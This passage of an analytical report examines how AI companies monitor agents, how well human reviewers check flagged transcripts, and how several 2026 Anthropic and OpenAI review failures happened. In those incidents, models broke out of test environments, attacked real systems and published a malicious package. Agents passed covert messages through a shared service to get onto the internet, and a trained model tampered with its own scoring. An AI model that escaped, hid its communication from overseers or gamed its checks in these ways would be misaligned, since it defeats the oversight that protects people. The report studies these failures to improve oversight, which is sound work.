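3. The bank sets performance thresholds. Here it decides that a ratio of observed to expected defaults above 1.2 requires an investigation, and that one above 1.5 stops automatic approvals.
4. The model predicts that 10 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, and 16 per cent do. The ratio of 1.6 exceeds both thresholds, so automatic approvals stop while the validators look for the cause. The bank can then adjust the model's outputs by hand, recalibrate it or rebuild it.
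5. Internal auditors later check whether the monitoring was rigorous and whether staff followed the policy. They do not repeat the validation.

The thresholds are invented, because regulators let each bank set its own. Banks also decide how often to monitor a model, depending on how important it is and how often new data arrive. Regulators expect more scrutiny of models that affect large portfolios or help the bank meet legal requirements. For an unimportant model, it may be enough to track its performance and notice if it becomes important.

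The regulators recommend that banks validate the models they buy and compare the outputs with actual results, even if the vendor withholds its code or data. They also want banks to consider several models together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. On independence, they consider the rigour of a review more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, but they warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives.

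The OCC had already relaxed its approach to smaller banks in October 2025, when it said it would not give them negative feedback solely for how often or how widely they validate models, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). No regulator appears to have published a recent survey of how many banks follow these practices or how many validators they employ.

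The April guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised to ask for information about how banks use them. On 4 November it issued a framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

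Under the OCC's framework, examiners look more at what could go wrong and how freely a system acts than at how advanced it is. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC places real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that, for the riskiest uses, examiners may ask whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says the framework also covers kill switches for agents that act incorrectly.

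### What AI companies can borrow

Named owners, agreed thresholds and independent checks would all work at an AI company. If every metric had a threshold and a named person who must respond when it is crossed, the workshop participant who did not know what happens after an anomaly would have an answer. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when a product launch is near. Independence matters for automated monitors as well as people, because a monitor that shares flaws with the agents it watches poses the same risk that bank regulators see in models built on the same data.

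The comparison with outcomes is much harder to adopt for AI agents, because no later test result will establish whether an agent that used a colleague's access key meant any harm. A company can use its reviewers' verdicts instead. If they confirmed 40 per cent of flags with a severity of 7 last month but only 15 per cent this month, the monitor, the agents or the reviewers have changed. This is a kind of calibration check, but it counts the reviewers' mistakes as correct answers. Synthetic cases have known answers, but they cover only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to construct.

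General-purpose models also lack a narrow task. A sepsis model scores one risk for adult hospital patients, so staff can say what normal inputs look like and which errors matter. A chatbot's users may switch from homework to tax returns within a week without anything being wrong, and an error rate averaged over both would not be very useful. This is less of a problem for an organisation that uses the model for one purpose. A bank that uses it only to help assess loan applications can make someone responsible for it, set thresholds for that use and eventually see which borrowers repay. The company that built the model sees thousands of uses at once and seldom learns their outcomes.

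## How many alerts can people review, and how accurately?

Reviewers' accuracy and the amount they can read before it declines both matter when their verdicts have to substitute for known outcomes.

### Eighteen hours of reading

Suppose a company's models produce 10 million transcripts a day, of which 10 are concerning. A monitor checks every transcript with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It flags 9 of the concerning transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would take almost 1,700 hours, so about 280 people would each need to read for six hours a day.

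The company therefore adds a second filter, which keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 108 cases remain. Reading them takes 18 hours, which three people can manage. The table also shows what happens if the monitor's false positive rate doubles.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags from the monitor | 9 | 9 |
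| False flags from the monitor | About 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| True flags after the second filter | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| False flags after the second filter | 100 | 200 |
| Cases for people to read | 108 | 208 |
| Reading time at ten minutes each | 18 hours | 35 hours |
| Share of cases that are concerning | 7.5% | 3.9% |

These inputs are hypothetical. At 108 cases a day, the three reviewers would read about 15 times as many transcripts a week as Anthropic's researchers do.

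Doubling the false positive rate adds almost 17 hours of reading but no concerning cases. If the company still has only 18 hours for review, its reviewers can read 108 of the 208 cases. If they chose at random, they would find about 4 of the 8 concerning ones. They could also read all 208 and spend five minutes on each instead of ten.

The most optimistic assumption is probably that the second filter keeps only 1 per cent of the false flags. It sees only transcripts that one monitor has already flagged, and a similar model may flag them again for the same reasons. If it kept 5 per cent, reviewers would have about 508 cases to read, which would take about 85 hours, even with the better monitor.

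### Why people miss rare cases

Even after both filters, only about one case in 13 is concerning. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 simulated baggage-screening study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did.

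Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The clinic and the session differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the mammograms came from real patients.

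People can miss more targets because they have become more reluctant to report one, or because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else. Researchers separate the two with a pair of formulas:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the value that has a share p of the standard normal distribution below it. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report. In the clinic the radiologists found 70 per cent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 20 per cent of the healthy cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of 0.2. In the session they found 88 per cent of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27 per cent of the healthy cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of −0.3. So they were more reluctant to report in the clinic and perhaps also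 somewhat worse at telling the cases apart, though the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

Across the literature, only the reluctance to report rare targets appears consistently. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell whether a target is present. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The true shift may be smaller than the average across these studies, because small studies reported larger effects, which can mean that unremarkable results went unpublished.

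People in these experiments look for a known shape and usually answer within seconds, whereas a transcript reviewer reads for minutes, looks for misconduct that may take an unfamiliar form, and knows why the monitor flagged the case. She also seldom learns whether she was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every answer, probably because they kept seeing how rare the targets were. In some experiments where people sorted ambiguous items without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count milder examples as targets once clear ones became rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen a serious case for weeks might therefore overlook the next one or start to escalate trivial ones.

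There is some evidence that rarity also affects how well people review text. In a simulated office job with 300 emails per person, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1 per cent of the messages than when they made up 5 or 20 per cent. It seems reasonable to expect that transcript reviewers also miss more when problems are rare, but not to assume that they match the radiologists' 30 per cent miss rate.

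### Agreeing with the machine, or ignoring it

A reviewer also knows the monitor's conclusion before reading the transcript, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) gives a recent example from reviews of AI-made video advertisements. AI judges listed possible faults, and five reviewers could accept each finding or add their own. They accepted 75 per cent of the findings about how the product looked. When two reviewers examined 60 of the advertisements without seeing any findings, their labels supported only 46 per cent of the judge's.

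If both percentages applied to the same findings, at least 29 of every 75 accepted findings would lack support from the blind labels. Some of these may be real faults that the two reviewers overlooked, so this is a rough measure of how far people deferred to the judge. Seeing the findings also made reviewers' judgments more alike. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when neither could see the findings, but about as many as everyone else when she could see them. A company that treats agreement between its reviewers as a sign of accuracy should therefore check whether they had all read the same machine verdict first.

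Alert fatigue has the opposite result, because people who get too many poor alerts stop responding to them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. The clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders also lowered acceptance, but the researchers found no sign that a heavy workload did so by itself. The nurses at the University of Michigan whose complaints led to a pause in sepsis alerts were reacting to a familiar problem. The 30 per cent figure probably doesn't carry over to transcript reviewers, because reading flags is their job, whereas these clinical alerts interrupt people who are busy with something else.

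Security operations are a closer match, since analysts there also read records of computer activity to look for misuse. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. The interviewees attributed most false alarms to "benign triggers", events that the tool detected correctly but that had a legitimate explanation. An agent's use of a key shared by the whole team would be one such trigger, and better detection wouldn't remove the flag.

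Both tendencies can affect the same reviewer. If 12 of every 13 flags are false, she has good reason to expect the next one to be false and will find it easy to dismiss. She may also defer to the software when its summary gives an innocent explanation. A summary that describes a flagged action as routine therefore gives her two reasons to close the case, so the company should be most careful about how its software words such summaries.

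### People who check the work of agents

Few experiments have directly tested how well people review agents' work. In the most detailed one covered here, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

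They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Rarity cannot explain these failures, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect of some kind.

Programming skill made a clear difference. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company hiring reviewers should probably care more about whether they understand the work than how much they have used the tools.

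Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so more time alone might not have helped those who missed it. Still, the company with 208 cases and 18 hours should hesitate to halve the time for each case. Participants who resolved defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. Software that counts clicks to check whether people are working could therefore penalise careful reviewers.

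A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person who worked with a team of agents at an X-ray facility. Across three experiments, the person detected only 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the errors made by one group of agents, but sometimes noticed things the agents had missed, such as results that made no physical sense. The agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs, so a reviewer can leave the search for error messages to software and check whether the outcome makes sense.

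People can also struggle to agree on what counts as a violation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), people labelled 120 agent sessions and found it difficult to decide whether an agent had followed its policy. The benchmark's automatic scoring matched their final labels in an estimated 82 per cent of sessions for task success, but only 65 per cent for policy. One AI judge never failed a session that people had passed, so all its mistakes on that measure were failures it missed. A monitor this lenient would give reviewers few false alarms but make the agents seem better behaved than they are.

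*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked its AI judges by having one person review 30 transcripts without seeing the judges' verdicts. In one disagreement, the person had ignored file edits that seemed unimportant, although the written definition covered any editing, creation or deletion of files. The study attributes this to the person's misreading. That is fair under the definition, but a reviewer's view that an edit is harmless may also be evidence that the company's definition is too broad.

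Narrow questions seem to make human review more reliable. For *SecondChance* (2026), two of the researchers separately read ten agent conversations and answered six questions about each, such as whether the user had explicitly agreed to a change after the agent described it, with "unsure" as an option. They agreed with each other, and with an AI's labels, on all 60 answers. The sample was very small, and both researchers knew the project well. But a reviewer can answer "did anyone issue this key to the agent?" far more reliably than "is this transcript concerning?", and she knows whom to ask if she can't answer it herself.

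None of these studies measures how often professional reviewers catch misconduct in flagged transcripts. As a rough illustration, if reviewers recognised 70 per cent of concerning cases, as the radiologists in the clinic did, they would find between 5 and 6 of the original 10. They would find about 3 if they recognised 39 per cent, as the programmers did.

### Do explanations help?

A monitor that gives reasons as well as a score is not reliably easier to check. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools to examine a model, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists build models for a living, so a reviewer without that training would probably do no better with a chart of activations.

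In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases with X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a deliberately biased model, and some came with an image highlighting the areas that influenced the prediction.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
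|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73% |
| Sound prediction | 76% |
| Sound prediction with explanation | 77% |
| Biased prediction | 62% |
| Biased prediction with explanation | 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered only about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance. The explanations often highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, but clinicians still followed the model's prediction. Unlike a highlighted patch on an X-ray, a monitor's written reason contains a claim that a reviewer can check.

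*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Saving time is useful, but the added confidence is a drawback if it discourages people from looking further.

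*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat log with a diagram of the agent's workflow. People who saw the diagram remembered 94 per cent of the agent's major steps, significantly more than those who read the chat, and understood the process better. The diagram helped most clearly with finding errors that changed the workflow itself. It was less useful in a task where the agent treated a fictional place as a European one, presumably because every step looked normal. For the borrowed key, a diagram would help if it showed the failed access and the search for another way in as separate steps, because a single box labelled "get access" would hide the problem.

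AI help improved human review in a study of default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people with and without an assistant that cited passages from the case documents. Over 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reading time by more than a quarter. People using it flagged fewer false problems and showed no sign of missing more real ones. The law divides this task into separate requirements, and the evidence is in the documents, so a person can check whether a cited passage supports the assistant's claim. Much of transcript review could be done the same way.

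### How a summary passes on its errors

Summaries save the most time, and companies such as Anthropic already use them to decide which transcripts people read. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, documents errors in an automated evaluator that summarised what an agent had done and then judged it. Sometimes the summary described actions that had never happened, and the later stages of the evaluation treated them as fact.

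The researchers therefore told their human annotators to check each alleged action against the agent's record, including its screenshots. Annotators could use the summary to find the right place in the record, but could not assume that it gave the correct step. They also had to ignore words such as "malicious" and first establish only whether the action had taken place. This is sensible advice for any reviewer, because accepting such a word means accepting a judgment she is supposed to make herself.

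A reviewer can easily disprove an invented action by looking for it in the transcript, but an omission is harder to notice. Suppose the summary of the session with the borrowed key reads "The agent retrieved the project's access key and completed the job." Each part is roughly true, but the summary leaves out the failed access and the search through a colleague's files. A second model that ranks cases from their summaries then gives this one a low severity, and nobody opens the transcript. Even a reviewer who saw the summary would have no reason to ask whose key it was. A third model that checks the ranking would not help if it also has only the summary.

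Companies can reduce this risk by linking every sentence of a summary to the steps it describes, and by having the model that assigns severity read the original transcript. Reviewers can't use the links to find what a summary leaves out, so they also need to read some transcripts in full before seeing the summary. If ten minutes is enough to read a full transcript, doing this for one in ten of the 108 daily cases would take less than two hours, which the original estimate of 18 hours already includes.

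### Which cases to read first

When there are more cases than reviewers can read, which ones go unread depends on the order they are ranked in. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a test in October 2026 in which a model's ranking did badly. He works for the security software company Alias Robotics and was testing its own small language model for security work. He combined 1,588,769 security alerts into 47,064 groups by computer, type of alert and five-minute period. Of these groups, 1,621 belonged to known attacks. He asked how many of those 1,621 an analyst would see if they could read only about a quarter of the groups each hour.

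The model's ranking kept 6.0 per cent of the attack groups, much worse than the roughly 25 per cent that choosing at random would have kept. A ranking that used only alert counts kept 42.4 per cent. Larger models did barely better than the first model, keeping at most about 8 per cent.

Mayoral-Vilches blames the input, which gave the model only the type of alert and a rough count. The 1.6 million alerts had only 181 distinct descriptions, so the model had little information to distinguish a real attack from noise. He limits the finding to this kind of input, and a model that reads whole transcripts has much more information. An analyst can notice an attack without seeing every group. Several of the models that kept under 9 per cent of the groups still surfaced about half or more of the 48 attack stages. The company had no commercial reason to publish a result this bad, so I would give it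 more weight than the usual vendor test.

Ranking by alert count suits attacks that set off many alerts, but an agent that borrows one key may produce a single flag and end up at the bottom of the list. Review teams should compare any model-ranked queue with a simple count and with a random order before relying on it.

Disagreement between models has worked better as a signal. *EviSearch* (2026) used two AI agents to extract data from clinical trials into a table, and sent people mainly the cells where the agents disagreed. These made up 15.6 per cent of the table but contained 40 per cent of its errors. Checking them raised the table's accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent, while checking the same number of randomly chosen cells raised it to 93.0 per cent. The other 60 per cent of the errors were elsewhere in the table, and people had to check almost two thirds of it to reach 98 per cent accuracy.

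Severity levels are a coarse ranking, useful for deciding how fast someone must respond. None of these experiments tests them on transcripts. A company can check whether they also sort cases correctly by having people read a random sample from the lowest level.

### Second readers, planted cases and breaks

If two readers each miss 30 per cent of concerning cases and either can escalate a case, together they miss only 9 per cent, provided their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes often overlap because subtle cases are hard for everyone. If the second reader misses 70 per cent of what the first one missed, the pair still misses 21 per cent. Two readers also raise more false alarms than one. With a false alarm rate of 20 per cent each and independent mistakes, they would wrongly escalate 36 of the 100 harmless cases instead of 20, and the reading would take 36 hours.

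*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. For transcripts, a second reader probably adds most if she has different expertise from the first, such as a security analyst who follows a safety researcher, and doesn't see the first verdict. A company could reserve double reading for the cases that would do the most harm if closed by mistake.

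Planting synthetic cases in the review queue has better support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, such as by making them answer more slowly or search in pairs. The only method that worked was to include short periods when targets were common and searchers received feedback, but this also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets work just as well scattered among the real images as they do in bursts. Their later experiments suggest that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common and depends on how closely the planted targets match the real ones. Transcripts planted to look like sabotage may therefore do little to help reviewers notice an agent that carelessly deletes files.

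Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared double reading with planted targets at the same workload. In double reading, two people searched every image and a third settled their disagreements. With planted targets, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on the planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. People found more targets this way but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, meaning how well they told images with targets from those without, did not clearly improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They tested only a few dozen volunteers, on letters and simulated tumours.

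The trade-off may be more attractive for transcripts than for breast screening, where a false alarm frightens a healthy woman and leads to further tests. A false alarm over an access key usually means that someone has to message a colleague. The company with 108 cases would have to plant about 17 a day to raise the share of concerning cases from 7.5 to 20 per cent, which would add almost three hours of reading.

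The case for rotating reviewers and giving them breaks is more indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most missed rare targets to wandering attention. Shorter shifts should help if attention is the problem, but the experiment did not compare schedules. Reviewers may also not notice when they need a break. In the programming study, people were highly confident whether or not they had resolved the defect, and heart and breathing data from a watch did not reliably distinguish those who had from those who hadn't. A company that already plants cases could test its schedule with little extra work by comparing how many of them reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

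## Why have serious warnings been missed or dismissed?

Careful reading by a reviewer helps only if cases reach her and someone acts on what she finds. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several serious failures of review, most of which had little to do with how carefully anyone read. A setting at Anthropic prevented flags from being raised, and complete transcripts of break-ins went unread for months. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed correct flags, and OpenAI staff noticed dangerous behaviour but let it continue.

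### A setting that turned off the alarm and the log

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a press account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, reports that the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from then until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to Claude models and rate their answers. During that period, about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

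The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no flags to read. The contractors were not an obviously safe group, because outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have kept out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the gap, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and staff read 92 transcripts:

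| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations that could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

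Reading all 62 leaves little doubt about them, but the sample of 30 is much weaker evidence. If staff drew it from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, as many as 34 of those could have been real misuse, and the sample would still have had about a one in 20 chance of missing them all. This matters because a red-teamer has a ready excuse for asking about biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. At ten minutes each, the other 348 transcripts would have taken about 58 hours to read, which seems like little work to settle the question.

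The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 overlooked, and The Next Web doesn't report the scan's recall. If recall was 80 per cent and the errors were independent, the chance of missing all of five harmful conversations would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent, but the chance of missing one would be 20 per cent if there were only one. With a recall of 30 per cent, the chance of missing all five would be 17 per cent. The review is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, but it can't rule out one careful attacker, and it came too late to block anything.

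Anthropic now considers it more likely that similar gaps exist without its knowledge. It also corrected its February 2026 Risk Report, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

In April 2026 an outsider alerted Anthropic to a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Its staff could evidently respond quickly, but they had not detected the problem themselves.

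According to thezvi, the August report also covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Missing records are a bigger problem here than they were with the contractors. When Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs in two incidents, the monitor flagged both, and staff could return to the transcripts even though a later filter had left them out. If an agent without a log did the same, staff could see that the jobs were gone, but they couldn't read what someone had asked the agent to do or why it went ahead.

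### Break-ins that nobody read about for months

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day staff had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was from April.

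In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. Neither company learned this until July.

There were many signs to notice before then. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Early in one of them, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It published the package on PyPI, a public registry whose own security systems removed it after about an hour. The two victim organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

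Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening the security and monitoring of its internal agents, but it acknowledged in its August statement that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk tests, a few of them in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A review of a random tenth of the runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.9^6). A 95 per cent chance would have required reviewing about 39 per cent of the runs, and reviewers would still have had to recognise what they were reading. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.

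The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed another set of runs with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. In the missed runs, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

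US congressman Greg Casar had already criticised the delay before this incident became public. In a letter to Anthropic, his office put the delay at roughly three months and objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case raised the longest delay to about seven months. The objection about Anthropic's systems is hard to dismiss because both discoveries followed an outside event. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search, and the preparations for METR exposed what that search had missed.

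Anthropic searched much more widely only after that. It describes scanning about 481 million transcripts, which included training environments, logs of agents that worked for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, by looking for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

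Finding all four cases again is weak evidence that the scan works. A scan with 50 per cent recall would find all four about one time in 16, and this scan's designers already knew what the cases looked like. If there were ten more incidents, a scan with that recall would almost certainly have found at least one, but if there were only two more, it would have missed both a quarter of the time.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents it has studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. The cyberattack classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a classifier that checks the actions of coding agents would have blocked two. New offline monitors that read the chain of thought would have caught two incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. These results probably overstate somewhat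 how well the safeguards work, because Anthropic built several of them after learning of the incidents.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the classifiers off during the tests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. But a classifier can record an alarm without blocking anything. If Anthropic had run its classifiers this way, the test results would have stayed valid and someone could have received an alert. Anthropic also lost its record of alarms on the feedback platforms, because one setting controlled both recording and blocking.

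Anthropic has since asked its partners to check before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. It also ran monitors over its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach outside systems, but it did find configuration errors that models had used.

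### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Automated tools flagged some of Anthropic's training environments as broken or open to cheating, and people reviewed the evidence. Anthropic found that the reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

The company has not said why reviewers dismissed the flags. Overwork is one possible reason, because in the spring of 2026 problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them, but the company has not said whether most of the dismissals happened then.

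It is also hard to judge whether a model has cheated. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI points out that a hidden shortcut can be what a developer wants an agent to find, which makes it difficult to say where cheating begins. A reviewer who sees a model solve a task in an unexpected way may reasonably take it for good engineering. She may also be inclined to dismiss the flag because training can then carry on as planned, whereas somebody would have to repair the environment if she upheld it.

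Anthropic's response would help with both problems. Besides tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, it expects to work more closely with the people who built the environments to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria alone would leave reviewers with just as many false alarms and more work on each.

Wrongly dismissing a warning about a flawed training environment can do more damage than wrongly closing an ordinary transcript, where the reviewer misses only one session. A model may attempt the flawed environment many times during training, and each time it cheats successfully, the reward makes cheating more likely.

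To see how far this can go, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or where a quality review had found vulnerabilities. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked the systems of its developer and of outsiders, and tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment was far more extreme than the cases behind the dismissed flags, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, while a normal training run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control may have contributed to the break-ins during its tests, but it has not traced them to any particular environment.

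The company has not published how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, or how many they dismissed in total. Ten wrong dismissals would be 1 per cent of 1,000 dismissed flags, but 50 per cent of 20.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had three chances to recognise the danger before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and each time people saw part of it. The trouble began with Artifactory, a service that let agents install software without direct internet access. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent stuck on a training task left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes, wrote their own, and came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May some of them had used information from the board to get onto the internet.

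| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Undisclosed |
| 27 June | An alert about a search for open network connections, which responders traced to agents in a security test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A broken Artifactory service with unauthorised administrator access | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
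| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI does not appear to have said which team made the first observation, or whether that team told anyone. The notes may have looked like a curiosity at the time, but the agents were in training, so any behavior that nobody stopped could become a habit. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced improvised communication of this kind. The agents that set up a new message board in July had trained during the weeks when the first was in use.

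The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to explain, because the responders understood much of what was going on. They knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI has not given its reason for the decision. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit software vulnerabilities, so signs of hacking may have looked like agents doing their task. The responders do not seem to have known that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before.

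On 5 July staff acted much faster. They took the compromised service offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's developer on 6 July. These were sensible repairs to the software, but they did not change the agents' behaviour. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

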